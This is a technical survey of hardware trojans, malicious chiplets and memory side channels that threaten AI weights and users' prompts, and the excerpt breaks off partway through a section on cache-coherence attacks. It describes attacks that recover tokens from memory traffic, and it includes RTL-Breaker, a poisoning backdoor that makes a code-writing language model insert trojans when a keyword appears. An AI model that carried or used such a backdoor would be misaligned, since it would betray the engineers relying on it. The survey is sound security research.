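# Hardware trojans and untrusted chiplets as a threat to AI model weights and user data

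## How an AI chip is made and where it can be altered

A hardware trojan is a malicious addition or change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. It is part of the silicon, so no software update can remove it. Researchers have mostly studied trojans in cryptographic chips, where the target is a secret key. In AI accelerators, the targets are a model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and whatever its users type. These accelerators are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, lists trojans in GPUs or TPUs as a way to corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. It cites an earlier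 survey for this, not a trojan found in a shipping product.

### Trigger and payload

A trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) illustrates this with about the smallest trojan possible. The attacker taps two existing wires, T1 and T2, and inverts a third signal P whenever both carry a 1. Two logic gates are enough:

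P′ = P XOR (T1 AND T2)

As long as T1 or T2 is 0, the AND gate outputs 0 and P passes through unchanged, so the chip behaves as its designers intended.

If T1 and T2 were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, this trojan would fire a quarter of the time and ordinary testing would catch it. To avoid this, attackers choose signals that rarely take their triggering values together, or use more signals. A trigger that needs one exact pattern on 32 independent wires, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, fires on about one in 2³² (4.3 billion) random patterns, but an attacker who knows the pattern and can supply it needs only one attempt. The trigger can also be a counter that activates the payload only after a long run of events.

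Payloads vary just as much. In an example from *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), a rare input makes a multiplexer (a switch that selects between signals) send secret data to an output in place of the normal signal. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) includes a trojan that activates when the bits of a received byte read the same forwards and backwards. It then stops a counter from resetting, which corrupts later transmissions. One in sixteen random bytes would meet that condition, so a real attacker would want a rarer trigger.

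### Inside the package

Nvidia's Rubin, in production in 2026, is an example of a current accelerator. It looks like one chip but contains many pieces of silicon, called dies. Lithography machines can print only a limited area at once, and according to Lockwood, Rubin and its predecessor Blackwell each combine two GPU dies of that maximum size. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe two more small dies in the Rubin package, one of which holds the circuits that connect the GPU to the Vera CPU that runs alongside it. The package also contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. A chiplet is a small, separately made chip that joins others in one package to work as a single processor.

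In many such packages the chiplets sit on an interposer, a layer that carries the wires between them. A passive interposer holds only wires, while an active one also holds logic, such as the routers of a network. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) note in *2.5D Root of Trust*, a review of chiplet security, that manufacturers typically make active interposers on old, cheap processes (65 or 90 nanometres). A trusted domestic factory could therefore plausibly produce them.

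Chiplets exchange data over an on-package network. A request typically carries the sender's identifier, a memory address and an instruction to read or write. In a system with shared memory, an address refers to the same location whichever chiplet sends the request, so a chiplet can try to read its neighbours' data unless something along the route blocks the request.

Processor cores keep copies of recently used data in small, fast caches, so chiplets that share memory need a way to keep those copies consistent. Suppose a core on chiplet A has a copy of the value at address 1000 and a core on chiplet B is about to overwrite that value. B requests exclusive ownership of the address, A receives an instruction to discard its copy, B writes, and A's next read fetches the new value. This hardware protocol is called cache coherence. It runs beneath the operating system and, as Williams and colleagues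 point out, does not itself enforce memory permissions, which is why a malicious chiplet can abuse it.

### Where the weights, prompts and answers sit

An attacker targeting a machine that runs an AI model might want to steal the weights, read the users' prompts and the model's outputs, or control whether the results are correct. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, also lists training data and the databases that models consult as targets, but the first three aims involve what passes through an accelerator during inference, when a trained model runs to produce answers.

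The weights normally start in storage, pass through the CPU's memory and over the CPU–GPU link, and then stay in HBM while the model is in service. Operators split a large model across many accelerators, so each one holds only a share. To generate each token (a word or fragment of one), the GPU reads the weights it needs from HBM into small memories next to its arithmetic units, so the weights cross the same wires repeatedly. Even if the data in memory are encrypted, they must be decrypted before conventional arithmetic units can use them. The memory access pattern (the sequence, size and timing of reads and writes) also remains visible.

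Prompts arrive over the network at the CPU, where software converts the text into numbers and passes them to the GPU. The GPU keeps intermediate results for the whole conversation in HBM beside the weights, and the output returns through the CPU. User data are therefore exposed in the CPU's memory, in HBM and on the link between them. If the chiplet that connects the CPU to the GPU contained a trojan, prompts would pass through it all day, but the full weights might pass through only once, when the model loads.

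The correctness of a model's answers depends on the chip's arithmetic units, its memory and every wire between them, and a payload as small as the two-gate inverter could disturb any of these. It is much harder to tell whether one flipped signal would change an answer in a way useful to an attacker.

### From licensed block to data centre

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), written by Rekhi and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a chip's life into stages from concept to disposal. It concludes that a trojan circuit can be added to the chip only during design, integration or manufacturing, before the package is sealed.

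**Design.** Engineers describe the circuit at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language that resembles a programming language. They write some blocks themselves and license others, often standard parts such as memory controllers and link interfaces. Design software then converts the description into gates and wires. A malicious employee can alter the design most easily because he knows what each signal does and which combinations of signals almost never occur. A vendor of licensed blocks knows less about the whole chip but may not need that knowledge, because every weight the GPU reads from memory passes through the memory controller.

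Attackers can also get in through the software, and AI coding tools have given them more ways to do so. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack named RTL-Breaker, in which poisoned examples in public code repositories train a language model to write trojans into circuit code when a request contains a rare keyword. The attacker never touches the victim's files, but the attack works only if the victim uses a model trained on the poisoned code and includes the keyword in a request.

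**Integration.** An integrator combines the blocks into one design. *CITADEL* (2026) assumes that the integrator is malicious and that the designer and factory are honest. The integrator can edit the RTL code but has no access to the physical layout, so they must build the trojan from signals already in the design and keep the code working.

**Hand-off.** The design company sends the foundry, the factory that will make the chip, a layout file containing the geometry of each layer. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who intercepts this file, breaks into the foundry's submission portal or works at the foundry with access to its files. The attacker replaces one standard cell (a pre-drawn logic gate) with another from the same library. Production then runs as usual, and nobody else has to cooperate. In electron-microscope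 images of chips from four manufacturing generations, 90 to 28 nanometres, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that look the same or nearly the same but compute opposite results. They used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor core. The attacker must also work out which cells to swap, which takes more knowledge of the circuit than the swap itself.

**Foundry.** The best physical evidence is for attacks at this step. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) took the role of a single rogue foundry employee who has only the finished layout. They extracted the list of gates from it, then used a standard feature of commercial design software, meant for late corrections, to add their circuit in space occupied by filler cells. They estimated that the whole attack takes a little over an hour. They then had a 65-nanometre test chip made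 with four cryptographic cores, each containing a trojan that leaks the secret key through the chip's power consumption. The leak worked on every sample they tested. Power consumption is a side channel here, an unintended signal from which an observer can infer secrets. It is also a covert channel, a hidden path for sending data out, because the trojan modulates it deliberately.

The employee does not have to understand the whole chip. Perez and Pagliarini assume only that he can recognise one cryptographic core by its regular structure. *T-TER* (2019) divides the attack into finding empty space, finding an accessible stretch of a security-critical wire, and connecting the two. The large, repeated arithmetic arrays of an accelerator might be as easy to recognise as a cryptographic core, but Perez and Pagliarini's experiment did not involve an AI chip, and it used a 65-nanometre process, whereas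 Rubin is made on a 3-nanometre one.

Rekhi and colleagues rank designers as a more serious threat than foundries. On their relative scale, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They argue in part that a manufacturer must add hardware, which makes the trojan easier to find. The cell swaps of Dorschel and colleagues add no hardware, so this argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, but the designer still has an advantage in choosing a good trigger.

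**Memory supplier.** An HBM stack consists of layers of memory on top of a base die with its own logic. If a supplier altered the base die, weights and conversations would pass through the altered circuit, and the supplier wouldn't need to know anything about the GPU's internals. To interpret the data, the attacker would need to know how the software arranges the model in memory. If the GPU spreads its data evenly over eight stacks, each stack holds only an eighth of it, though one supplier could provide all eight.

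**Packaging and data centre.** The packaging company mounts the dies on the interposer. It cannot easily add gates to a finished die, but it could in principle substitute a whole chiplet or interposer if it knew the connections well enough to make a working replacement. That is an inference from how these packages are assembled, and it is hard to reconcile with NIST's rule that trojans enter only before packaging. The product then changes hands several more times. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that many customers buy through equipment makers, system integrators and distributors. These firms, and the data centre's operator, can tamper with circuit boards or firmware, or attach probes, without touching the circuits inside a die.

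### Trojans, bugs, firmware and probes

Hardware can be compromised through an accidental design flaw as well as through a trojan. Whoever discovers a flaw first can exploit it, whereas the author of a trojan knows the trigger from the start. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and a careful attacker might well prefer a trojan that looks like a mistake.

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts and controls it. An attacker who replaces it may gain nearly everything a trojan offers, but the owner can, in principle, reinstall a clean version. Physical attacks require someone at the machine. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack, in which researchers with physical access to a GPU extracted entire models without altering the chip, by reading the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer. An attack can also combine these categories. For example, a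 foundry employee can use the power-leaking trojan of Perez and Pagliarini only if he, or an accomplice in the data centre, can measure the chip's power.

To defend against a dishonest operator, chip makers offer trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine. The customer checks them through attestation, in which the device signs a statement of which hardware and software it is running. The environment and its attestation both depend on a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct, but a trojan may be in that component.

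### How mixed are the packages of 2026?

Few companies yet buy chiplets from several vendors and combine them in one package, although much of the research on malicious chiplets assumes that they do. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues wrote that one vendor designs, and a second manufactures, "nearly all chiplets" in existing multi-chiplet packages. They expect companies to spread the work over many more firms in the near future, for economic reasons. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites reports that Rubin's successor, due in 2027, will keep two GPU dies from the same foundry, TSMC.

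Williams and colleagues do not list the exceptions, and it is unclear whether they count memory. If memory counts, every Rubin package contains an exception. The Investor (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive confirmed Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as suppliers of Rubin's HBM, and that industry estimates give SK hynix 60 to 70 percent of the supply and Samsung 25 to 30 percent. SemiAnalysis believed Micron was effectively out of the running, so outsiders disagree about whose silicon is in the package. Lapedus quotes a note that attributes a delay to Rubin to problems with SK hynix's base die. The CPU uses a more common type of memory, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Tech LPDDR5X Memory for Vera Rubin Platform* reports that Taiwan's Nanya is also a supplier.

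A malicious third-party compute chiplet placed next to an uncompromised GPU is mostly a problem for future products. Knechtel and colleagues argue that AI accelerators would be especially exposed to one, because language models move their weights in large, highly predictable transfers. They don't demonstrate such an attack, and they say that existing work on language-model hardware has looked at single-die chips. Chip companies already depend on foundries and licensed design blocks, so those risks apply to current products. NIST (2026) reports that at its April 2025 workshop with AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and others, the companies' top goal for both the next year and 2028–2029 was being able to trace where their chips had come from.

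## What memory access patterns reveal about a model and its inputs

A trojan in an HBM stack, or in a chiplet between the processor and memory, can observe the access pattern even when the processor encrypts the data, because an ordinary memory chip needs a readable address and a read or write command for each access. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) identify four quantities that an observer can measure and report knowing of no others that are fundamentally different. The four are how often the chip accesses the same byte, how much data it moves between writing an address and reading it back, how long each step takes, and how much data it transfers in total.

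None of the four requires the attacker to decrypt anything. If a chip writes to addresses 5,000 to 5,999 and then reads the same addresses, an observer can tell that one step produced a thousand bytes and the next step used them, even without knowing their values.

### How traffic gives away a network's structure

In 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh showed how much an attacker can learn from such observations. They targeted convolutional networks, which are mostly used to process images. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. The input is a stack of grids called channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue), and each filter produces one channel of output. The attacker wants to know the number of layers and the shape of each. According to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Hua, Zhang and Suh took their measurements through a hardware trojan they had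 added themselves.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes how an attacker first uses memory accesses to find the boundaries between layers. The accelerator writes each layer's output to memory and reads it back as the next layer's input, so a new layer has begun when the chip starts to read addresses it has just written. Connections that skip over a layer are also visible, because the chip rereads an older output that the following layer has already used.

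Next, the attacker sorts the memory addresses by whether the chip reads or writes them. The chip reads filter weights but never writes them, reads the layer's input, and mostly writes the layer's output. Each kind of data occupies a continuous stretch of memory, so the length of the stretch gives the size of that data.

The sizes then constrain the shape of the layer. With C input channels, K output channels and filters R values wide and high, a layer has R × R × C × K weights. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, give the standard relation between the input width X and the output width X′:

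X′ = (X − R + 2P) / S + 1

P is the padding, the number of extra values the chip adds at each edge, and S is the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step. The same relation holds for the height.

Suppose that every value takes one byte and the attacker measures 200,704 bytes of input, 401,408 bytes of output and 73,728 bytes of filters. Suppose also that the output has the same height and width as the input. The output is twice as big, so it must have twice as many channels, and K = 2C. The filter size then gives R × R × C × 2C = 73,728, or R × C = 192. If the images and filters are square, each guess about the number of channels fixes everything else:

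| Input channels | Input height and width | Output channels | Filter | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 0.75 × 0.75 | impossible |
| 64 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 3 × 3 | 231 million |
| 16 | 112 × 112 | 32 | 12 × 12 | 925 million |

(Layers with 4 channels or 1 channel also fit, but they would need filters of 48 × 48 or 192 × 192.)

The 3 × 3 and 12 × 12 filters both match the traffic exactly. The width formula gives some reason to prefer 3 × 3, because with a stride of 1 that filter needs one value of padding at each edge to keep the width at 56, whereas a 12 × 12 filter would need five and a half to keep its image's width unchanged. But some software pads the two edges unequally, so the attacker can't exclude 12 × 12 on that ground alone. The attacker can tell the two apart by run time. Each weight is used in one multiplication per position in the image, and the 112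 × 112 image that goes with the 12 × 12 filter has four times as many positions as the 56 × 56 image that goes with the 3 × 3 filter. An attacker who roughly knows the accelerator's speed, perhaps from other layers, should notice a fourfold difference in run time.

The calculation uses the number of distinct addresses, not the total traffic, because a chip with little internal memory may read the same weights several times.

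The memory access patterns of real networks often fit several possible structures. Hua, Zhang and Suh narrowed AlexNet, a well-known image network, to 24 candidates, and the more modular SqueezeNet to nine, assuming that all its repeated blocks were identical. They suggested training each candidate briefly and discarding the inaccurate ones. Weerasena and Mishra considered 24 too many and studied accelerators that pass data directly between neighbouring arithmetic units. They report that they used the way these chips reuse data to fully recover the structures of AlexNet and three other networks.

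An attacker may be able to learn a model's structure without tapping the memory. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack by a program that runs on the same CPU as the victim's model and observes the cache they share. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and the program can infer from the cache how often the victim calls the multiplication routines and how large the matrices are. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, a filter matrix has 576 columns and the input has 64 channels, so each filter covers 576 / 64 = 9 positions and is 3 × 3. For a VGG-family network, *Cache Telepathy* reports that the attack reduced the number of possible structures from more than 10³⁵ to 16. Mohammadi and colleagues also give 16 as the final figure, but their starting figure for VGG-16 is 5.4 × 10¹², presumably because they use a different rule for what counts as a possible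 structure.

### Weights from skipped zeros

A network's weights are much more valuable than its structure. Hua, Zhang and Suh had a separate method for inferring the weights. It works only on accelerators that reduce memory traffic by not writing zeros, a technique called zero pruning. Many convolutional networks pass their results through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the chip skips those zeros, an observer can tell from the writes which results were positive, or at least how many.

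If an output depends on a single non-zero input x, its value before ReLU is wx + b, where w is the weight and b is the bias, a constant. The attacker submits inputs with different values of x and watches for a write to memory. If the write occurs while x is below 2 and stops at 2, then 2w + b = 0, so w = −b/2. The attacker has learned the ratio of the weight to the bias without seeing either, and can repeat the procedure for the other weights in the filter.

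This attack works only if the accelerator skips zeros and the attacker can submit chosen inputs many times and observe the resulting writes. If the crossing point lies outside the range of inputs that the system accepts, the attacker learns only a limit on the ratio. In deeper layers, the attacker can't set the inputs directly and has to control them through the layers already recovered. *CSI Neural Network* similarly criticizes this work and another attack, on an accelerator built from a reprogrammable chip, for targeting "very special design choices for neural networks".

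HuffDuff, a later attack, uses skipped zeros to find filter sizes. As Shrivastava and Sarangi describe it, the attacker submits images that are all zeros except for a single 1, then measures the volume of non-zero data. In the simplest case, with positive weights and no bias, a 3 × 3 filter produces nine non-zero outputs if the 1 is in the middle of the image, six if it is at an edge and four if it is in a corner. A 5 × 5 filter would give 25, 15 and 9. HuffDuff targets accelerators for pruned networks, which have had many of their weights removed, so the real counts are less regular.

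### Why language models leak text more readily than weights

Language models repeat the same kind of block many times. Someone observing memory traffic could in principle count the blocks, measure the size of their weight matrices, and track the length of a conversation from the stored intermediate results, which grow with each token. If the model is open-weight, its structure is already public.

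The weights remain hidden as long as the encryption holds. An ordinary dense model reads all the weights in its blocks for every token, in an order fixed by the software. Two models with the same structure but different weights therefore produce the same sequence of addresses, however long an observer watches. In the 2018 attack, zero pruning made the access pattern depend on the weights. But Jo, Park and colleagues note in *SparSEEty* (2026) that models with activation functions other than ReLU and its variants produce a negligible proportion of zeros unless someone modifies them.

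Researchers have also extracted weights through signals other than memory access patterns. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, which recovered convolutional weights from the electromagnetic emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. The attackers knew the network's structure, chose the inputs and recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days. Shrivastava and Sarangi call a physical attack on the parameters of large language models, which have billions of weights, very hard and regard smaller networks as the main targets.

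Most attacks that use memory access patterns against language models aim to recover what people typed and what the model answered. The attacker already has the model, or at least its file or a closely related model.

### Text from table lookups

Before a model can process a token, the software looks up that token's row in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If each row contains 4,096 two-byte numbers, it takes up 8,192 bytes, and the row for token 5,000 starts 40,960,000 bytes into the table. Anyone who sees the address being read can therefore identify the token. The software also feeds each generated token back into the model, so an observer can recover the answer as well as the prompt.

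In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this into a working attack on ordinary desktop computers. Their spy program needs no special privileges, but it has to run on the same machine as the model and be able to open the model file. The operating system keeps one copy of the file in memory, shared by the spy program and the program running the model. The spy program removes a row of the embedding table from the cache, waits, and times how long the row takes to load again. A fast load means the model has used the row in the meantime.

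The raw results omit some tokens and include false ones. The prompt's tokens are also out of order, because the model processes them in parallel. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to repair the text. One reconstructs the answer, using the regular timing of token generation to separate real tokens from noise. The other puts the prompt back in order, using the answer as context.

Across five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, the average character-level similarity to the originals was 94.8 percent for reconstructed answers and 82.7 percent for reconstructed prompts. Similarity in meaning was 98.7 percent for answers and 98.0 percent for prompts (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures). The prompts averaged only 24 tokens. For a set of prompts with about 180 to 210 tokens, character-level similarity fell to between 32 and 34 percent, but similarity in meaning stayed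 above 92 percent.

The scores for meaning somewhat overstate how much the cache data adds to the attack. When Gao and colleagues guessed the prompt from the answer alone, with no cache data about the prompt, they still scored 91.5 percent for meaning, against 96.9 percent with the data. Character similarity is a better measure of what the cache contributed, and it rose from 55.2 to 76.2 percent with the data. Recovering the exact characters matters for names, account numbers and other details that a good paraphrase would lose.

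The attack worked on all ten software frameworks tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when a GPU did most of the computation. The exception, Hugging Face Transformers, performed the embedding lookup on the GPU, so the lookup did not go through the CPU's cache. Moving the lookup to the GPU may not prevent the attack on every machine. *SLAC* (2026) describes token recovery on Apple chips, where the CPU and GPU share a cache. The attacker profiles the 3,000 most common tokens, which cover over 95 percent of the tokens in the test prompts. A local copy of the same model is then used to choose among the tokens that fit each trace.

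Other tables also leak information. The tokenizer is the software that splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it. *OTRO* (2026) argues that an observer who can see which table entries the tokenizer accesses can reconstruct the prompt exactly, even if the tokenizer runs inside a trusted execution environment. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) covers the software that turns the model's tokens back into text.

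These are all software attacks on unmodified hardware. A trojan on the memory path could record addresses directly, without guessing them from load times or sharing a file with the victim. It would miss any lookup served from a cache, but an embedding table with 128,000 rows of 8,192 bytes is about a gigabyte, far more than most CPU caches hold. This is an inference from the software attacks, and Gao and colleagues did not test altered hardware.

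### Text from experts and neurons

Many language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Each expert's weights are stored at their own addresses, so memory traffic can reveal which experts the router selected.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked how much text an attacker could recover from a model's expert selections. They used gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the selection carries at most about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits across all 24 layers. They put the limit at 206 bits based on measured frequencies. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits, which leaves plenty of room for redundancy.

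A decoder was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and the experts selected for each token. Given only the expert selections for new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately recovered 63.1 percent, so the surrounding tokens help a great deal.

Nuriyev and Kulp gave their decoder complete, error-free expert choices from every layer. They did not collect these choices through a side channel, and they did not test long texts or other models. The attacks in *MoEcho* (2025) do use hardware side channels to infer the active experts, and then recover prompts and answers. According to Nuriyev and Kulp, *MoEcho* used sources such as the GPU's performance counters, a less capable decoder than theirs, and prompts built from templates.

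The traffic would be harder to interpret on a busy server, which processes tokens from many users together and can load an expert once for all of them. If 64 tokens each chose 4 of 32 experts at random, the chance that a given expert went unused would be (28/32)⁶⁴, or about 0.02 percent. The chip would therefore read nearly every expert in every layer, whatever the users had typed. The attacker would then need to learn how the chip distributes the tokens among the experts, and couldn't do so from the weight reads alone.

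Jo and colleagues demonstrated a complete attack, from observing memory accesses to recovering text, on a model inside a confidential virtual machine. This type of trusted execution environment protects a customer's whole virtual computer from the cloud operator. The machine used Intel's version, TDX, and ran PowerInfer, which runs models faster by skipping the weights of inactive neurons. The pattern of skipped weights depends on the text, much as the pattern of skipped zeros depended on the image in the 2018 attack.

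The attacker controls the host computer's software. TDX lets the host block access to a page, a small unit of memory, and notifies it when the protected machine tries to use that page. To find out which pages hold which neurons, Jo and colleagues watched the machine load the model from disk. They then monitored 100 neurons in the first layer, at most 0.028 percent of the neurons of this kind. For each position in the text, they ran their own copy of the model to rank the likely next words and chose the highest-ranked one that would have activated the same neurons.

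The reconstructed prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 1 is a perfect match. Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which a customer might not notice. The attack still worked with 400 neurons when the customer had added a private adapter, a small set of extra weights for a particular task. It requires software that skips inactive neurons, inference on a CPU, and knowledge of the base model's weights. Few large services are likely to meet all three conditions, though more developers could start skipping inactive neurons to save money.

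Attention (the mechanism that relates tokens to one another) and the stored state of a conversation have had less scrutiny. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, says that nobody had systematically studied leaks from either one inside trusted execution environments.

### A timing leak that nobody planted

Hardware without malicious circuitry can leak information too. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server CPUs. To save power, the processor shuts AMX down in stages when the unit is idle. An AMX operation takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully powered and about 20,000 if it has shut down completely. A program that shares a CPU core with an AI model can time one AMX operation of its own to learn how recently the model used the unit.

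The amount of work a model does reveals something about its training data only if that amount differs for text the model has seen before. In some models it does, because they stop early or choose a smaller expert when they are confident, and models tend to be more confident about their training examples. In a later article also called *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues built such a model with a 24-layer expert and a shallower one. They trained it on 784 English sentences and designed it to send training examples mostly to the shallower expert.

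The attacker submits a sentence, times AMX and guesses whether the sentence was in the training set. The guesses were right 81 percent of the time. The attack identified 78 percent of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. If only one candidate sentence in a hundred came from the training set, fewer than one in twenty flagged sentences would be training sentences, so the attack is more useful for checking a few sentences the attacker already strongly suspects than for searching through many candidates.

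Kalyanapu and colleagues call their results upper bounds, and their accuracy depended heavily on the model's design. They identified the chosen expert every time when the two experts differed by at least eight layers, 82 percent of the time when they differed by four, and 46 percent when they differed by two, which is no better than guessing. A table in the article describes the target as a model with a billion parameters, but an experiment with a training set of 784 sentences is far from representative of a commercial system.

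Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that the most practical full fix, switching AMX off whenever the core changes tasks, would increase power use by 2 to 12 percent. An attacker could design a leak like this into a chip as a trojan that passes for a mistake. An inspector who compared the chip with its design would find no discrepancy, because the leak would be part of the design.

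### Hiding the pattern

The simplest countermeasure is to add dummy accesses. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe a scheme that adds 784 dummy writes to 1,568 real ones in the first layer of a small image network. The next layer never reads the dummies, so an attacker can discard them. DNNCloak, a more elaborate scheme, makes the chip read its dummy data and write them back. But the contents of those addresses then stay the same, and an observer can notice this even when the data are encrypted, if the key hasn't changed.

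Another approach is to shuffle the addresses, which hides where a piece of data is stored. But the chip still reads the data just as often, and the average amount of traffic between a write and the matching read barely changes. The chip also needs a large table to track where each piece is stored.

Oblivious RAM is a stronger form of shuffling that makes the sequence of visible addresses independent of which data the program wants. In the "square-root" version that *OTRO* adapts for tokenizers, a table of 10,000 entries would sit in memory in a secret random order, next to about 100 dummy entries and a small holding area for 100 items. For each lookup, the processor scans the whole holding area. If the entry isn't there, the processor fetches it from the shuffled table and adds it to the holding area. If it is there, the processor fetches an unused dummy. An observer sees the same scan each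 time, followed by one fresh, random-looking address. After 100 lookups, the processor reshuffles the table.

This extra reading takes time. *OTRO* reports that straightforward oblivious methods were too slow for serving language models, so it proposes a specialised one. The basic scheme also leaves the number of lookups visible, which reveals the approximate length of the prompt. There is little reason to use it for a model's dense layers, because the chip reads them in the same order whatever the text is.

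Gao and colleagues suggest lower-overhead fixes for their attack. The software can load a private copy of the model instead of sharing the file, though this made loading 17 percent slower and used nearly 32 percent more memory when two or more copies of the model were running. The operating system could also restrict which programs may share the file, or the CPU could reserve part of its cache for the model. These measures would stop a spy program but not a trojan that records addresses on the memory path.

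Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that an attacker can defeat defences that add random dummy traffic to a layer's true traffic. The true traffic is the same on every run, so the attacker can run the model repeatedly and average the observed totals. Suppose the true traffic is 401,408 bytes and the chip adds a random amount between 0 and 20,000 bytes. After 10,000 runs, the average will typically be within about 60 bytes of 411,408, and an attacker who knows that the dummy traffic averages 10,000 bytes can subtract it. The smallest total will also be close to 401,408 bytes.

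A designer could keep the noise settings secret, but an insider at the chip company may leak them if they are fixed in the hardware. Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke six published countermeasures in at most 60,000 runs each by combining averaging, leaked constants and knowledge of typical network shapes. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on real chips.

Shrivastava and Sarangi's design, NeuroPlug, compresses each layer's data before encrypting them and adds dummy data. The attacker observes CX + N, where X is the original size of the data, C is the compression ratio and N is the amount of dummy data. An attacker who removed N perfectly and was left with 100,352 bytes still couldn't tell whether the chip had compressed 200,704 bytes to half their size or 401,408 bytes to a quarter. In nine comparable networks, Shrivastava and Sarangi found that compression reduced the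 data by a factor of between 1.5 and 40. Averaging over many runs doesn't help much, because C either stays the same from run to run or changes in ways the attacker can't predict.

Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that an attacker facing NeuroPlug would have to consider about 10⁷⁰ combinations of layer sizes for VGG16, compared with 10²⁶ for the same additive noise without compression. (In their introduction they say that the method enlarges the search by roughly 10⁷⁰ times, but these figures imply a factor of 10⁴⁴.) The number is about 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet18 and 10²⁶ for the smaller AlexNet. In simulation NeuroPlug was about 15 percent faster than DNNCloak, the closest competitor, because compression reduces memory traffic. The additional circuits would occupy about 1.6 square millimetres, which they call modest, although the accelerator they used for comparison measures only 5.5 square millimetres.

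The search-space figures depend on what the attacker is assumed to know about compression, and they do not prove that the design is secure. Some information still leaks. On one statistical measure of how closely memory traffic tracked the hidden layer parameters, NeuroPlug scored 0.436, compared with 0.846 for DNNCloak and 0.234 for random data. The performance results come from simulations of three convolutional networks trained on small images. Shrivastava and Sarangi say that the design would also work for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but they give no results for them. NeuroPlug also hides only the sizes of layers, whereas in most of the recent attacks on language models the attacker is assumed to know the structure already and tries to recover the text.

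In NeuroPlug, Shrivastava and Sarangi also trust the accelerator, along with the CPU and caches, and place the attacker in the system software or on the memory bus. This threat model covers a trojan in a memory stack, but a trojan inside the accelerator could record the layer sizes before the chip compresses any data.

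## How a malicious chiplet can read and rewrite shared memory

A malicious chiplet that shares memory with its neighbours may be able to request data from that memory directly and replace it, whereas an attacker who watches encrypted memory traffic has to infer what the data are. In simulations, researchers have used cache coherence to read and replace data in this way.

### Why memory permissions do not apply

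A program refers to memory by virtual addresses. When it reads or writes, the processor core looks up the address in tables that the operating system maintains. The tables give the physical address, the actual location in memory, and show whether the program may read or write there. If the program lacks permission, the core blocks the access and raises an error. Operating systems rely on this check to stop one user's program from accessing another user's data.

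The core checks permission before any coherence message goes out. The message contains a physical address, and the components that receive it carry out the request without checking permission again. In *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022), Chacon, Williams and colleagues therefore put their trojan in a cache controller, which manages a core's caches and exchanges coherence messages with the rest of the system. From there the trojan can request any physical address. No program asked for the data, so no core raises an error, and software cannot see the messages.

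Earlier trojans in on-chip networks had to sit on the route between the victim and the memory controller to alter passing packets. A malicious chiplet is not normally on that route, but it doesn't need to be, because the coherence protocol sends it messages about the victim's data.

Chacon and colleagues studied a protocol called MOESI Hammer, which they say many AMD processors use. It moves data in 64-byte blocks called lines. A directory, split among the memory controllers, records which core holds which line, but it has entries for only some lines. When a core requests to write to a line that has no entry, the directory broadcasts the request to every core. Each core discards any copy it has and sends an acknowledgement.

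### Four basic attacks

In each of these examples the victim is a core on chiplet A, and the trojan is in a cache controller on chiplet B.

A trojan can read passively using only the directory's broadcasts. When the victim is about to write to a cache line, the directory tells every other core to discard its copy, and the trojan records the address.

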